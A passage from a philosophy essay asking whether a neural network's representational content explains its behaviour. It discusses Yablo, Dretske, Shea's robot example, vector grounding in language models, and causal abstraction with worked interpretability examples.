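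Even the case for higher-level causes is weaker for networks than for pigeons. On Woodward's version of proportionality, omissions make an explanation worse, and a complete specification of a network's weights and activations omits nothing, although someone still has to work out what it implies. That specification is stored on disk, but nobody has an equivalent for the pigeon Sophie, so "red" may be the best explanation available in her case. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues more generally that proportionality cannot rescue mental causes from exclusion.

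Yablo acknowledges that proportionality seems to count against wide content. A person who wants water reaches for a glass, but so would their counterpart on Twin Earth, who wants a different liquid. The fact that the desire is for water therefore looks like an unnecessary detail, just as scarlet did.

Yablo replies that only a cause's own parts can disqualify it. A desire for water need not specify any particular inner state, and if it doesn't, that state isn't part of the desire and can't disqualify it. Ruling out the desire would require a much stronger principle, "superproportionality", on which a cause must screen off every other candidate and no other candidate may screen it off. Hardly anything would be a cause by that standard. Yablo makes a deliberately crude estimate, giving each test an even chance of being passed. With two candidates, there is a 56% chance that neither qualifies,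 and with four, a 94% chance that none does.

This reply works against the fourth premise if "makes a difference" means "makes a difference when everything inside the network is held fixed". It shows that a duplicate with the same output isn't enough to rule out content as a cause, but not that content is a cause.

For that, Yablo offers some positive examples. In one, he becomes anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. There are indefinitely many ways he might think of himself as being there, and nothing internal may unite them, so the best way to pick out all the states that make him anxious is to say that they are about Paris. (Another of his examples, winning a quiz because one's beliefs are mostly correct, is about success.)

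A language model might provide a similar case. Suppose it adds a warning whenever a prompt concerns a certain medicine, whether the prompt gives the brand name, the chemical name or a description in another language. If these prompts affect the output through different internal states, perhaps those states have only their content in common. But if the states all feed into one direction that triggers the warning, a causal explanation can cite that shared direction without mentioning the medicine. Which is true of a given network is an empirical question. Even if the pathways never meet, a defender of the original argument could say that the warning has several causes and that content only helps us to list them together.

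### Program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede that content does not produce behaviour, but argue that a property can explain an effect without producing it. They distinguish causal efficacy, which belongs to physical properties, from a weaker causal relevance that higher-level properties can have. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, particular molecules break the glass. The temperature still explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call this a "program explanation". A computer program can likewise ensure that a suitable event happens in the machine without being one of the events that cause the result.

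In the same way, "the classifier represented blue feathers" could explain the label "blue jay" if representing blue feathers ensures that the network contains some state that raises the score for that label. The chance-made duplicate is no objection, because a hammer blow could also crack the flask, yet the temperature still explains the crack when the water boils. Program explanation can therefore accommodate wide content, unlike narrow functional-role theories.

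But it is unclear whether content ensures anything about the output. If a decodable but unused state counts as a representation, then representing blue feathers doesn't guarantee any effect on the label. We can require that a network use a state before we call it a representation, but then part of the guarantee comes from the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about mental states that philosophers define by their effects. If being in state F just means being in a state that causes G, then "F causes G" is true but uninformative.

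If the guarantee holds, a program explanation is useful to someone who doesn't know which direction in the network is responsible. It also implies that the label would have been the same if a different direction had represented the feathers. But once researchers have found the direction and measured its effects, they learn nothing more about how the network produced this particular output by citing the direction's content.

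### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske accepts that content adds nothing to the causes of one kind of effect, but looks for its influence on another. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he distinguishes the triggering cause of an event from its structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect.

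Dretske grants that an internal state triggers a bodily movement only through its intrinsic properties. But he thinks that what the state indicates can explain why it came to cause that movement. Suppose Lilian raises her hand to get the teacher's attention. Her belief that this will work causes the movement because, while she was learning, that internal state reliably occurred in situations where raising a hand gets attention. Dretske also identifies the behaviour with the whole process in which the belief causes the movement, rather than with the movement alone. On his view, a structuring cause, which explains why the state came to cause the movement, therefore explains the behaviour itself.

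In a neural network, gradient descent does this structuring. Suppose a network has to sort pictures of birds with blue feathers from pictures of birds without them. One unit, u, has an activation of +1 or −1 on each picture. To keep the example simple, we fix everything that comes before u and train only the weight w from u to the output, so that the output is w × u. The right answer, t, is +1 if the bird has blue feathers and −1 if it doesn't. Let the error on each picture be ½(t − wu)². Because u² is always 1, each step of gradient descent changes the weight as follows:

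new w = w + η(r − w)

Here η is the step size and r is the average of t × u over the training pictures. If half the birds have blue feathers, and u is wrong equally often about both kinds, then r is the correlation between u and blue feathers. If u matches the right answer in 90% of the pictures, r is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.5, w goes to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on towards 0.8. Other training sets give different weights.

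| Training pictures on which u matches the right answer | Correlation r | Final weight w | Output on a new picture where u = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 (blue feathers) |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 (no verdict) |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 (no blue feathers) |

An experimenter could lower the correlation between u and blue feathers by photographing birds without blue feathers against blue cloth, or birds with blue feathers in poor light. This would be an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it would change the weight. The new picture produces the same activation in u in all three networks, but their outputs differ because u had a different relation to blue feathers during training.

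The correlation therefore lets us answer a what-if question that we can't answer from the finished network alone. If a trained file and a duplicate produced by chance both contain a weight of 0.8, the correlation explains why the trained file has that weight, while the duplicate has it only by luck. This is new causal information, but it is about where the weight came from, and the same weight and activation produce the same output whatever their origin.

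Many critics think Dretske's account isn't enough. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), they wanted to know what content does each time a mental state causes a movement, but Dretske explained only why states of that type cause movements of that type. *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (Gładziejewski, 2015) likewise separates causal-historical explanations like Dretske's from accounts of how a system's parts give it an ability. The critics' complaint is fair if we want to explain why a classifier gave one photograph a certain label, but it is weaker if we want to know why the classifier relies on blue feathers at all.

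Another objection is that learning responds only to what is inside the system. The training program processes pixels, activations and labels, not birds. In the two imaginary laboratories, u correlated with feathers in one and with paint in the other, yet the weights came out the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Dretske could reply with a counterfactual. If the live birds had been a different colour, the photographs would have been different, and so would the weights. This seems right to me as an account of causation, since the birds can affect the weights through the photographs.

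A harder problem for Dretske is that the correlation differs from the content. The weight settles at 0.8 because u was right on only 90% of the pictures. Without the mistakes, it would have reached 1. Yet u's content, if it has one, would presumably still be "blue feathers" if u had been right on 95%. The correlation also explains the weight equally well if we decide that u represents any blue texture. To derive a content from the correlation, Dretske needs his further claim that a state represents whatever it has acquired the function of indicating. If that claim is true, some of the facts that give u its content also helped to cause the wiring, even in cases where u is now wrong.

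## Explaining success and failure by what a network represents

Even if content adds nothing to a causal explanation of why a network gives the output it does, it might still explain why that output is so often right. The philosopher Nicholas Shea develops a theory of content around this possibility in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He mainly discusses unconscious processing in brains, but regards accounts of this kind as "equally applicable" to deep neural networks.

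### Shea's theory

A hypothetical robot has to drive to its charger across a warehouse floor of 10 × 10 squares. Engineers trained its network by trial and error, strengthening whatever led it to the charger. The activations of one group of units, L, vary with the robot's square, and those of another group, G, vary with the charger's square. Later layers subtract L from G and send the result to the wheels. If the robot is at (2, 3) and the charger is at (7, 5), the difference is (5, 2), so the robot drives five squares east and two squares north. L depends on a camera that detects wall signs in daylight and on a counter of wheel turns in the dark.

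On Shea's theory, L and G have content only because the robot has a "task function", an outcome that a system produces across varied conditions and that some process has stabilised. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival can stabilise it. Reaching the charger qualifies because the robot manages it from any square, in light or darkness, and because training reinforced it.

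The system's internal states must also stand in "exploitable relations" to the world. Shea concentrates on two. A state can correlate with something, as L does with the robot's position, or a set of states can share a structure with something, as a map shares its layout with a city. The states also have to interact in a process that uses these relations to perform the task. Each step can be described without mentioning content, since subtraction works on the activations whatever they represent. But the steps must make sense given what the states represent, as subtracting the robot's position from the charger's does.

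The task also helps determine which content a state has. L represents the robot's position because its correlation with position explains how the robot finds its way back to the charger. L may also correlate with the battery's remaining charge, because the robot uses power as it drives away, but that correlation doesn't explain how the robot gets back.

Correct representation then explains success, and misrepresentation explains failure. "Success" here means performing the task, whether or not the task is a good thing to do. In a reply to critics, Shea points out that correct representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart.

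### From outputs to arrivals

Shea wants to explain why the robot reaches the charger wherever it starts and whatever the light, whereas a record of weights and activations explains why the wheels turned as they did on one journey.

The robot and the charger can occupy two different squares in 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways, each in daylight or in the dark, which makes 19,800 journeys. For any one journey, someone could trace the activations from the sensors to the wheels and check that the resulting turns lead to the charger. But the activations and the turns differ from journey to journey. The journeys all end at the charger, which is outside the network. If we describe only what happens inside the network, our account of the robot's success becomes a list of 19,800 separate cases. The content-based account covers them all: the robot represents where it is and where the charger is, and drives the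 distance and direction from the first to the second.

Yetman makes the same point with Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under changing conditions. Neurobiological explanations of two successful attempts will look very different, but the squirrel's representations of its goal and surroundings explain both. He adds that covering many cases is not enough, since a statement can cover every case without explaining any of them, as "what happens, happens" does.

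The comparison is a little unfair to the internal account, because nobody has to describe a network case by case. The single sentence "The output is G − L" is also true of all 19,800 journeys. But it only describes the commands to the wheels. It would still be true if L were unrelated to the robot's position, and then the robot would hardly ever arrive. To explain why the robot arrives, we have to add that L matches the robot's square and G matches the charger's.

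Suppose the same robot is driving east in the dark and its wheels spin on a patch of oil. The counter adds two squares that the robot never covered, so L takes the value that normally goes with (4, 3) while the robot is still at (2, 3). The charger is at (7, 5), so the network calculates (3, 2) instead of (5, 2). The robot stops at (5, 5), two squares short of the charger, because it misrepresented its own position.

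We can also predict the robot's next errors. If it sets off for a packing table at (4, 8), it will stop at (2, 8), again two squares too far west. It will keep missing by the same distance until the lights come on and the camera corrects L. If G had been wrong instead, the robot would have missed the charger but found the table.

Shea counts such patterns among the advantages of treating representations as real internal states. His own example is a system that computes how an object is moving by first representing the colour and motion of small patches of its surface. A mistake about the colour of a patch is likely to cause a mistake about the object's motion. If the processing runs only forwards, a mistake that first arises at the later stage will not affect how the system represents the patches.

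### Whether correlation is enough

A critic can accept all this and still explain the successes and the failure without appealing to content or calling anything true or false. L matches the robot's square on nearly every journey because of the way the camera and the wheel counter work. The network moves the robot to reduce the difference between G and L, and training kept this arrangement because it brought the robot to the charger. When the wheels slip, L and the robot's position differ by two squares, so the robot stops two squares from the charger.

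Shea replies that if the critic treats correlation, internal processing, robustness and training history as separate matters to examine afresh for each system, the explanations become too complicated and miss a pattern. These features tend to occur together because selection and learning favour outcomes that a system can bring about in many conditions, and calculating with states that track the world is a good way to do that. Someone who knows this can infer one feature from the others. For example, when a system has learned to do something robustly, it's worth looking inside it for states that correlate with the relevant parts of its surroundings.

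Another critic might accept that these features form a real cluster but refuse to call it "representation". Shea replies that he needs only the cluster to be real, so the remaining dispute is about the label.

That reply limits what content can add. If a state has content because of its correlations, its role in processing and its history, then a causal account that includes all three already covers whatever gives the state its content. Content does add something to an account of the network alone, because the robot's position isn't among the network's weights and activations. But if the account also includes the network's surroundings and past, content adds nothing further, except perhaps better organisation. Shea is neutral on whether contents cause anything and claims only that they are relevant to explanations, as in Jackson and Pettit's program explanations.

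Such explanations may also be circular. Some philosophers define a state's content as the condition under which the behaviour it prompts would succeed. "The robot arrived because L was correct" then means little more than that the robot arrived because conditions were right for arriving. According to Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith compared such explanations to saying that a sleeping pill works because of its power to cause sleep. Shea's theory does better because it requires L to have correlated with the robot's position when training stabilised the behaviour. If the warehouse hasn't changed much since then, L is probably still correct, which gives us reason to expect the robot to arrive.

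In *Content is pragmatic*, Frances Egan argues that content serves only heuristic purposes in cognitive science, and that Shea can settle exactly what a state represents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. In his book, Shea had already rejected her earlier view that content is a gloss that theorists put on a system and change to suit the context. He replied that a system's operating context is as much a property of the system as its internal states are. This seems right about whether L matches the robot's position, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But L correlates just as well with the position of the robot's camera, and that correlation explains the arrivals about equally well. Only convenience seems to favour one of these contents over the other.

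Shea also allows that content sometimes explains very little. He describes a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for thermal expansion, that controls a radiator valve and an air vent. It probably meets his conditions for having representations, but an engineer who knows how the sensors affect the valve and the vent, and how those affect the room, gains little or nothing from learning what the internal states represent. Shea writes in his reply to critics that representations "are not posited, they are discovered". Finding one in a network therefore doesn't guarantee that mentioning it will improve the explanation. The benefit is greater when the system succeeds in a wider range of conditions and in more varied ways.

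### An accurate map used backwards

Yetman objects to tying representation to success at all. He gives the example of a traveller who reliably gets lost because they are holding a good map of Toronto the wrong way round. The same map, used normally, would reliably get them home. If representations had to produce success, the traveller would have a map only when they held it the right way round, which Yetman calls "ad hoc and clearly false". He concludes that representations explain robust behaviour, whether it succeeds or fails.

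The robot can fail in the same way. Suppose a technician connects its motors backwards after training, so that every command has the opposite effect. The robot is at (5, 4) and the charger is at (7, 5). The network correctly calculates (2, 1), but the robot drives two squares west and one south and ends up at (3, 3). L and G were correct at the start, but the robot will fail like this on every journey.

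A correct representation therefore explains success only in combination with the way the system uses it. We also can't infer from a failure that some internal state was false. To tell whether the robot misrepresented its position, we would have to compare L with where the robot was when it set off, not just look at where it ended up. Content still helps to explain the failure, because the robot would not have gone in exactly the wrong direction if it hadn't represented its own position and the charger's accurately.

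Shea can explain why the miswired robot's states have contents that can be correct, since they acquired those contents during training, when the motors worked normally and the robot arrived. If the motors had been miswired from the start, training would probably have adjusted the weights until the robot arrived anyway. If it had never arrived, training would have had no success to stabilise. Yetman's map, by contrast, is accurate because a mapmaker made it so, and it would have been accurate even if nobody had ever used it properly. His example refutes the simple claim that correct representations bring success, but it is a weaker objection to a theory on which a state gets its content from a history of success.

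### What training selects for

The robot's training depended on whether it reached a real charger. Most neural networks don't move through a physical environment, which raises the question of whether training also gives their states functions, and whether those functions concern the world.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from the dominant account of functions in biology. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which is why hearts still exist. Likewise, an internal state has the function of carrying certain information if selection or learning preserved it because it carried that information. The state misrepresents when it fails to perform this function.

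Gradient descent looks like a process of this sort, since it preserves whatever reduces the error. But during pre-training, the main phase of a language model's training, the error measures only how badly the model predicted the next piece of text. The model's states might therefore have only the function of tracking patterns in text.

*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), the abstract of a talk for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, sets out three options:

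- the best existing theories of representation apply fully to current AI systems;
- they apply, but only with important changes;
- AI systems need a substantially different theory.

The speaker doubts that existing theories apply as they stand. The theories require causal links to the world, but almost all the systems researchers study are software without bodies that learns from texts and photographs people made. The theories also require selection, usually natural selection, and it's unclear whether training a network counts as the right kind of learning.

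Changing the theories is more plausible, but someone would have to show that links running entirely through human beings are good enough for a network's states to represent the world. They would also have to show that training preserves those states because of how the world is, and not merely because of how people represent it. If either defence fails, the states would represent only how certain groups of people represent things, so a language model's state might be about what people write about rain but not about rain itself.

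A new theory could avoid these demands, and the speaker finds the idea promising. But if it also relied on causal links and selection, it would be a modified version of the old ones. If it didn't, it might have so little to do with cognitive science that researchers would lose their justification for using that field's methods on networks. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any good theory for networks should still distinguish content from mere correlation, account for error, identify the vehicles and help predict the results of interventions. They add that the contents it finds might be partly or wholly "alien", because networks learn under such different pressures that they may not divide up the world as we do.

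### Whether a language model's states are about the world

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, who can only go from one meaningless string of characters to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding question about the lists of numbers inside a neural network the "vector grounding problem".

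They distinguish five meanings of "grounding". Four connect a representation to sensory images, to other words, to the understanding that speakers share, or to a store of facts. These are all further representations, so we would still have to ask how they are connected to the world. Only the fifth, "referential" grounding, answers that question, because it is the link between a representation and the thing it is about. A critic, Cojocariu (2026), agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that this is the relevant notion but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

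Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state has referential grounding only if it carries information about something in the world and selection or learning has given it the function of doing so. They argue that language models can meet the first condition through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others, who learned of it in turn, and a language model is another link in that chain. *Vector Grounding?* (2023), an online dialogue, opens with a similar comparison to blind people, who know a good deal about the visual world from what sighted people tell them. But blind people can also touch and hear things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière concede in their blog post that a language model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference.

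The requirement about function is harder to meet, and they rely mainly on the further training companies give a model after pre-training. In a simplified version, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, not just on the text. States that persist because they help the model give accurate answers therefore have the function of tracking the facts. The model need not always be right, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

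However, judges can only prefer answers they believe are accurate. Suppose they compare answers to 1,000 questions and are wrong about 50. A model whose states track the facts will lose on those 50, while a model whose states track the judges' beliefs will win on all 1,000. Training therefore favours tracking the judges' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' other 950 beliefs are true because of how the world is, so the facts still help explain which states survived. That reply is reasonable for the 950. But on the other 50, a model that gives the judges' false answer is doing what its training reinforced, which makes it hard to say that one of its states has failed to perform its function.

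The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raises a different objection. He thinks fine-tuning contributes little to what makes language models impressive, and finds it odd that it should determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is a separate question from whether its states have content. Some simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having such states.

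They argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict text more efficiently by working out the situation than by memorising wordings. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves in the board game from records of games and developed internal states that match the position on the board. But Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, and they expect pre-training on ordinary text to have this effect only in limited areas.

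If a model that had only been pre-trained ended up by chance with the same weights as a fine-tuned model, Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that it lacks whatever contents the fine-tuned model gained from fine-tuning.

Training a network on images as well as text does not necessarily make its states about the things pictured. The image model CLIP learned by matching photographs with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gave its states any function beyond the matching. If they are right, CLIP's blue-feathers direction may not be about feathers, even though it correlates with them and affects the label. In a blog post, they are more optimistic about recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Engineers train these models on images, language and records of movement, and at least some of the models' states persist because they help the robot choose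 actions with the right results. In this respect, the models resemble the warehouse robot.

### Agents with several goals

So far, we have considered one state and one task at a time. According to Sprevak and Fallon, people who believe that representations are real internal states usually do the same, and treat whether a system has one representation as largely independent of whether it has another. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea argues that this approach is incomplete when the system is an agent, which pursues its own goals.

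An agent's goals can conflict. In a blog post about the paper, Shea gives the example of not gorging himself at a buffet in front of his friends, because he wants to be respected as well as to eat. Someone who put food first at one moment and status first at the next would keep undoing what they had just done. Shea concludes that an agent needs ways to keep its representations consistent and to trade off its goals in a fairly stable way, and that this need grows as the agent's ways of choosing actions become more complex.

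Shea's claim is mainly about agency. A system whose representations weren't coherent could still have representations, but it would be less of an agent. Sprevak and Fallon take this to constrain what the representations are about. If we grant that a system is an agent, its representations must be coherent to some degree, so perhaps we should ascribe them together rather than one by one.

Coherence matters for explaining failure too. Suppose the warehouse robot also has to deliver parcels. It sets off for the charger, turns back for a parcel, turns round again and runs out of power between the two. L, G and the state that represents the parcel's position may all have been correct throughout. To explain the failure, we would have to look at how the robot's network weighs one goal against the other.

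## Representations as variables in a higher-level causal model

Shea's theory ties content to a system's history and surroundings as well as to its internal processing. Geiger and colleagues start with the internal processing. Psychologists and engineers often explain behaviour by describing a computation. For example, they might say that a child compares one pair of objects, compares another pair, and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues take this to be a kind of causal explanation, and take the representations it mentions to be variables in a simplified causal model of the system. On this view, a representational explanation doesn't compete with a full record of weights and activations, because it describes the same causes in less detail. (Not everyone agrees. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, for one, denies that computational explanation is causal.)

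People describe computations at several levels of detail. For example, the same training run can be correctly described as stochastic gradient descent, which engineers can implement in many ways; as Adam, a version with a particular schedule for updating the weights; or as Adam with a specific step size. It is difficult to say what makes a simple description true of a complicated system.

### Causal models and interventions

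A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is the rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and work forward until every variable has a value.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1, and three identical gates. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 if they differ. B2 compares A3 and A4 in the same way, and C compares B1 and B2. The circuit therefore computes whether two pairs show the same relation, as does the small hand-written network. The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of this task in 1983, and researchers have since used it to test abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

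A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, if B2 is held at 1, A3 and A4 no longer affect it. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constant from a run on a different input. The experimenter runs the model on a "source" input and records the variable's value, then runs the model on a "base" input while holding the variable at the recorded value. This limits the experiment to values that the system itself produces.

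Geiger and colleagues also allow more drastic operations, such as rewiring B2 to depend on all four inputs. They require only that the operations combine as hard interventions do, so that we can carry out one without disturbing another.

### When one model is an abstraction of another

Let L be a detailed, low-level model, such as a network, and let H be a simpler, high-level one, such as the circuit. H is an exact transformation of L if

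τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers. Aloud, this is "tau of the run of L under i equals the run of H under omega of i". The symbols have the following meanings:

- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network after that intervention;
- Run(L_i) is the set of values that all the network's variables then take;
- τ (tau) translates values of the network's variables into values of the circuit's variables;
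- ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit;
- H_ω(i) is the circuit after the translated intervention, and Run(H_ω(i)) is the set of values its variables then take.

So we get the same answer whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the circuit. The two models match in what happens and in what would happen under each of these interventions.

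A constructive abstraction assigns each variable of the circuit its own group of network variables. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to none. For each group, a map π (pi) translates the group's activations into a value of the circuit's variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that any such translation amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging some of their values. Merging values takes us from "scarlet" to "red" in Yablo's pigeon example, so a good abstraction can supply the proportional causes he wanted.

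A looser relation, abstraction under translation, lets us re-describe the network with a new set of variables before the grouping. Any re-description is allowed if it is one-to-one, so that no information is lost. Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system in this looser sense. They call this principle "No Computation without Abstraction".

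### The pair-matching network

The hand-written network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, y. Its weights are as follows, with one row for each sending unit and one column for each receiving unit.

```
       1  -1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
W1 =  -1   1   0   0    W2 =   1  -1   1   0    W3 =    1
       0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1        -0.99
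       0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1        -0.99
```

The first hidden layer contains the two pairs of comparison units that we have already met. Let d1 be the size of the difference between x1 and x2, and let d2 be the size of the difference between x3 and x4. The units in the second hidden layer then have the activations ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2, and the output is

y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99d1 − 0.99d2)

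The network's answer is "same relation" if y is 0 and "different relation" if y is positive. (Some copies of the paper show the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs. The network would then give the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, which this one simplifies, has the minus signs in its formula.)

To match the network with the circuit, we let B1 correspond to the first two units of the first hidden layer and B2 to the other two. Each variable is 1 if its two units have equal activations, which happens only when both are zero. C is 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the circuit.

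| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | y | Circuit: B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0), with the units for B1 taken from (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The last row shows an interchange intervention. The base input (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input (0, 1, 0, 0) both produce the answer "different relation". But if we run the network on the base input and give the first two hidden units the activations they have on the source input, the answer changes to "same relation". The circuit predicts this, because B1 changes from 1 to 0 and now equals B2.

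There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 such interventions on B1, another 256 on B2 and 4,096 on both at once. We don't need to run them all, because when the inputs are 0s and 1s, d1 is always 1 − B1, d2 is always 1 − B2, and the output depends only on d1 and d2. The circuit must therefore be right for every intervention, which makes it a constructive abstraction of the network.

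This gives a more precise meaning to Geiger and colleagues' claim that the network's hidden units represent sameness. On their view, the last two units of the first hidden layer get their content from B2, the variable they correspond to.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

The author of a network can give each variable its own units, but gradient descent usually doesn't. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should answer "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units have these activations:

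h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

The answer is "yes" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for any other input, so the network always answers correctly.

The hypothesis that h1 holds the first input and h2 holds the second fails a simple test. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replace the base's h1 with the source's. If the hypothesis were right, this would change the first input's value from 0 to 1 and the answer to "yes". Instead, h1 goes from −0.34 to 0.60, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "no".

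The guess fails because the hidden activations are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the new coordinates are x1 and x2. We can then replace the first coordinate, which changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), and rotate the result forward again. The hidden activations are now 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "yes", the correct answer. The network did contain the two variables, but each was spread across both units.

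Here the angle is known in advance. In a trained network, with many more dimensions, researchers have to find the rotation, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose. They keep the network and the high-level model fixed and choose a layer and a number of dimensions for each high-level variable. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations in the chosen layer.
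2. Replace the dimensions assigned to a variable in the base run with those from the source run.
3. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the one that the high-level model gives under the matching intervention.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the two agree more often.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interventions on which the outputs of the network and the causal model agree. Few real networks would score 100%, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions. The original method requires researchers to decide how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) changed the method so that the search could learn this number, and applied the new version to the language model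 Alpaca.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with 16 units per layer on the pair-matching task. With eight rotated dimensions for each of B1 and B2, the circuit scored 100% in the first hidden layer. The best groups of unrotated units that they found by brute-force search scored 60%, and the closest unrotated match to the learned rotation scored 73%, where guessing would give about 50%. A rival model, in which the network merely stores the first object and does everything else in one step, scored about 50%. (These are the best of three attempts, on the data they used to find the rotation.)

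Even when a variable gets a perfect score, we can be wrong about what the network represents. In another experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, when the sentences differ only in a word such as "taxi" or "car". A variable for whether the first word entails the second scored 100%. But another rotation split its dimensions almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The apparent representation of entailment was a pair of representations of words. The same test on the pair-matching network failed to split "the first pair matches" into representations of the objects.

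### Mappings that do the work themselves

Abstraction under translation allows any one-to-one re-description, not only mild ones like rotations. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a second circuit in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Nothing uses D1, yet we can still recover the variables of the original circuit by setting B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct.

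This re-description is one-to-one, so the original circuit is an abstraction under translation of the second one. But holding D1 at 1 has no effect on the second circuit's output. Setting B1 to 1 corresponds to holding D1 at 1 and also rewiring D2 so that it compares only the last two inputs. Geiger and colleagues say there is "a sense" in which the second circuit represents whether the first pair matches, and that the vehicle would have to be understood through this operation, not as a set of points in activation space. On the accounts of Harding and Yetman, D1 is just a decodable state that the system doesn't use.

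Such worries predate deep learning. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that ordinary physical objects implement every simple automaton, and in 1992 John Searle made a similar argument. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B and A, while a rock goes through three slightly different physical states, r1, r2 and r3. If we count r1 and r3 as A and r2 as B, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine. The usual reply is that this mapping is too lenient, because it leaves out what the rock would have done in other circumstances and treats each state as a whole without parts. David Chalmers therefore required that parts of the computational state correspond to parts of the physical system, with matching causal relations between them.

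Causal abstraction makes a similar demand, but it doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be of any form, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite strings of text is;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
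- in every layer, some pattern of activations would produce any given output;
- the network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers with room to spare;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on each layer's activations still determining the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the value any variable of the algorithm should have and store it in a separate coordinate. After an intervention on that coordinate, the mapping can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. This requires complete information about the network, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

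The hand-written network doesn't satisfy the second assumption. Its first hidden layer has the same activations for (0, 0) as for (1, 1), so no mapping could recover x1 from that layer. The assumption is more realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, it almost certainly holds before training for transformers, the design most language models use.

Their result is narrower than Putnam's because it covers only networks that meet these conditions and algorithms that give the right outputs. But it is harder to dismiss, because the mappings preserve the algorithm's parts and correctly reproduce its response to interchange interventions.

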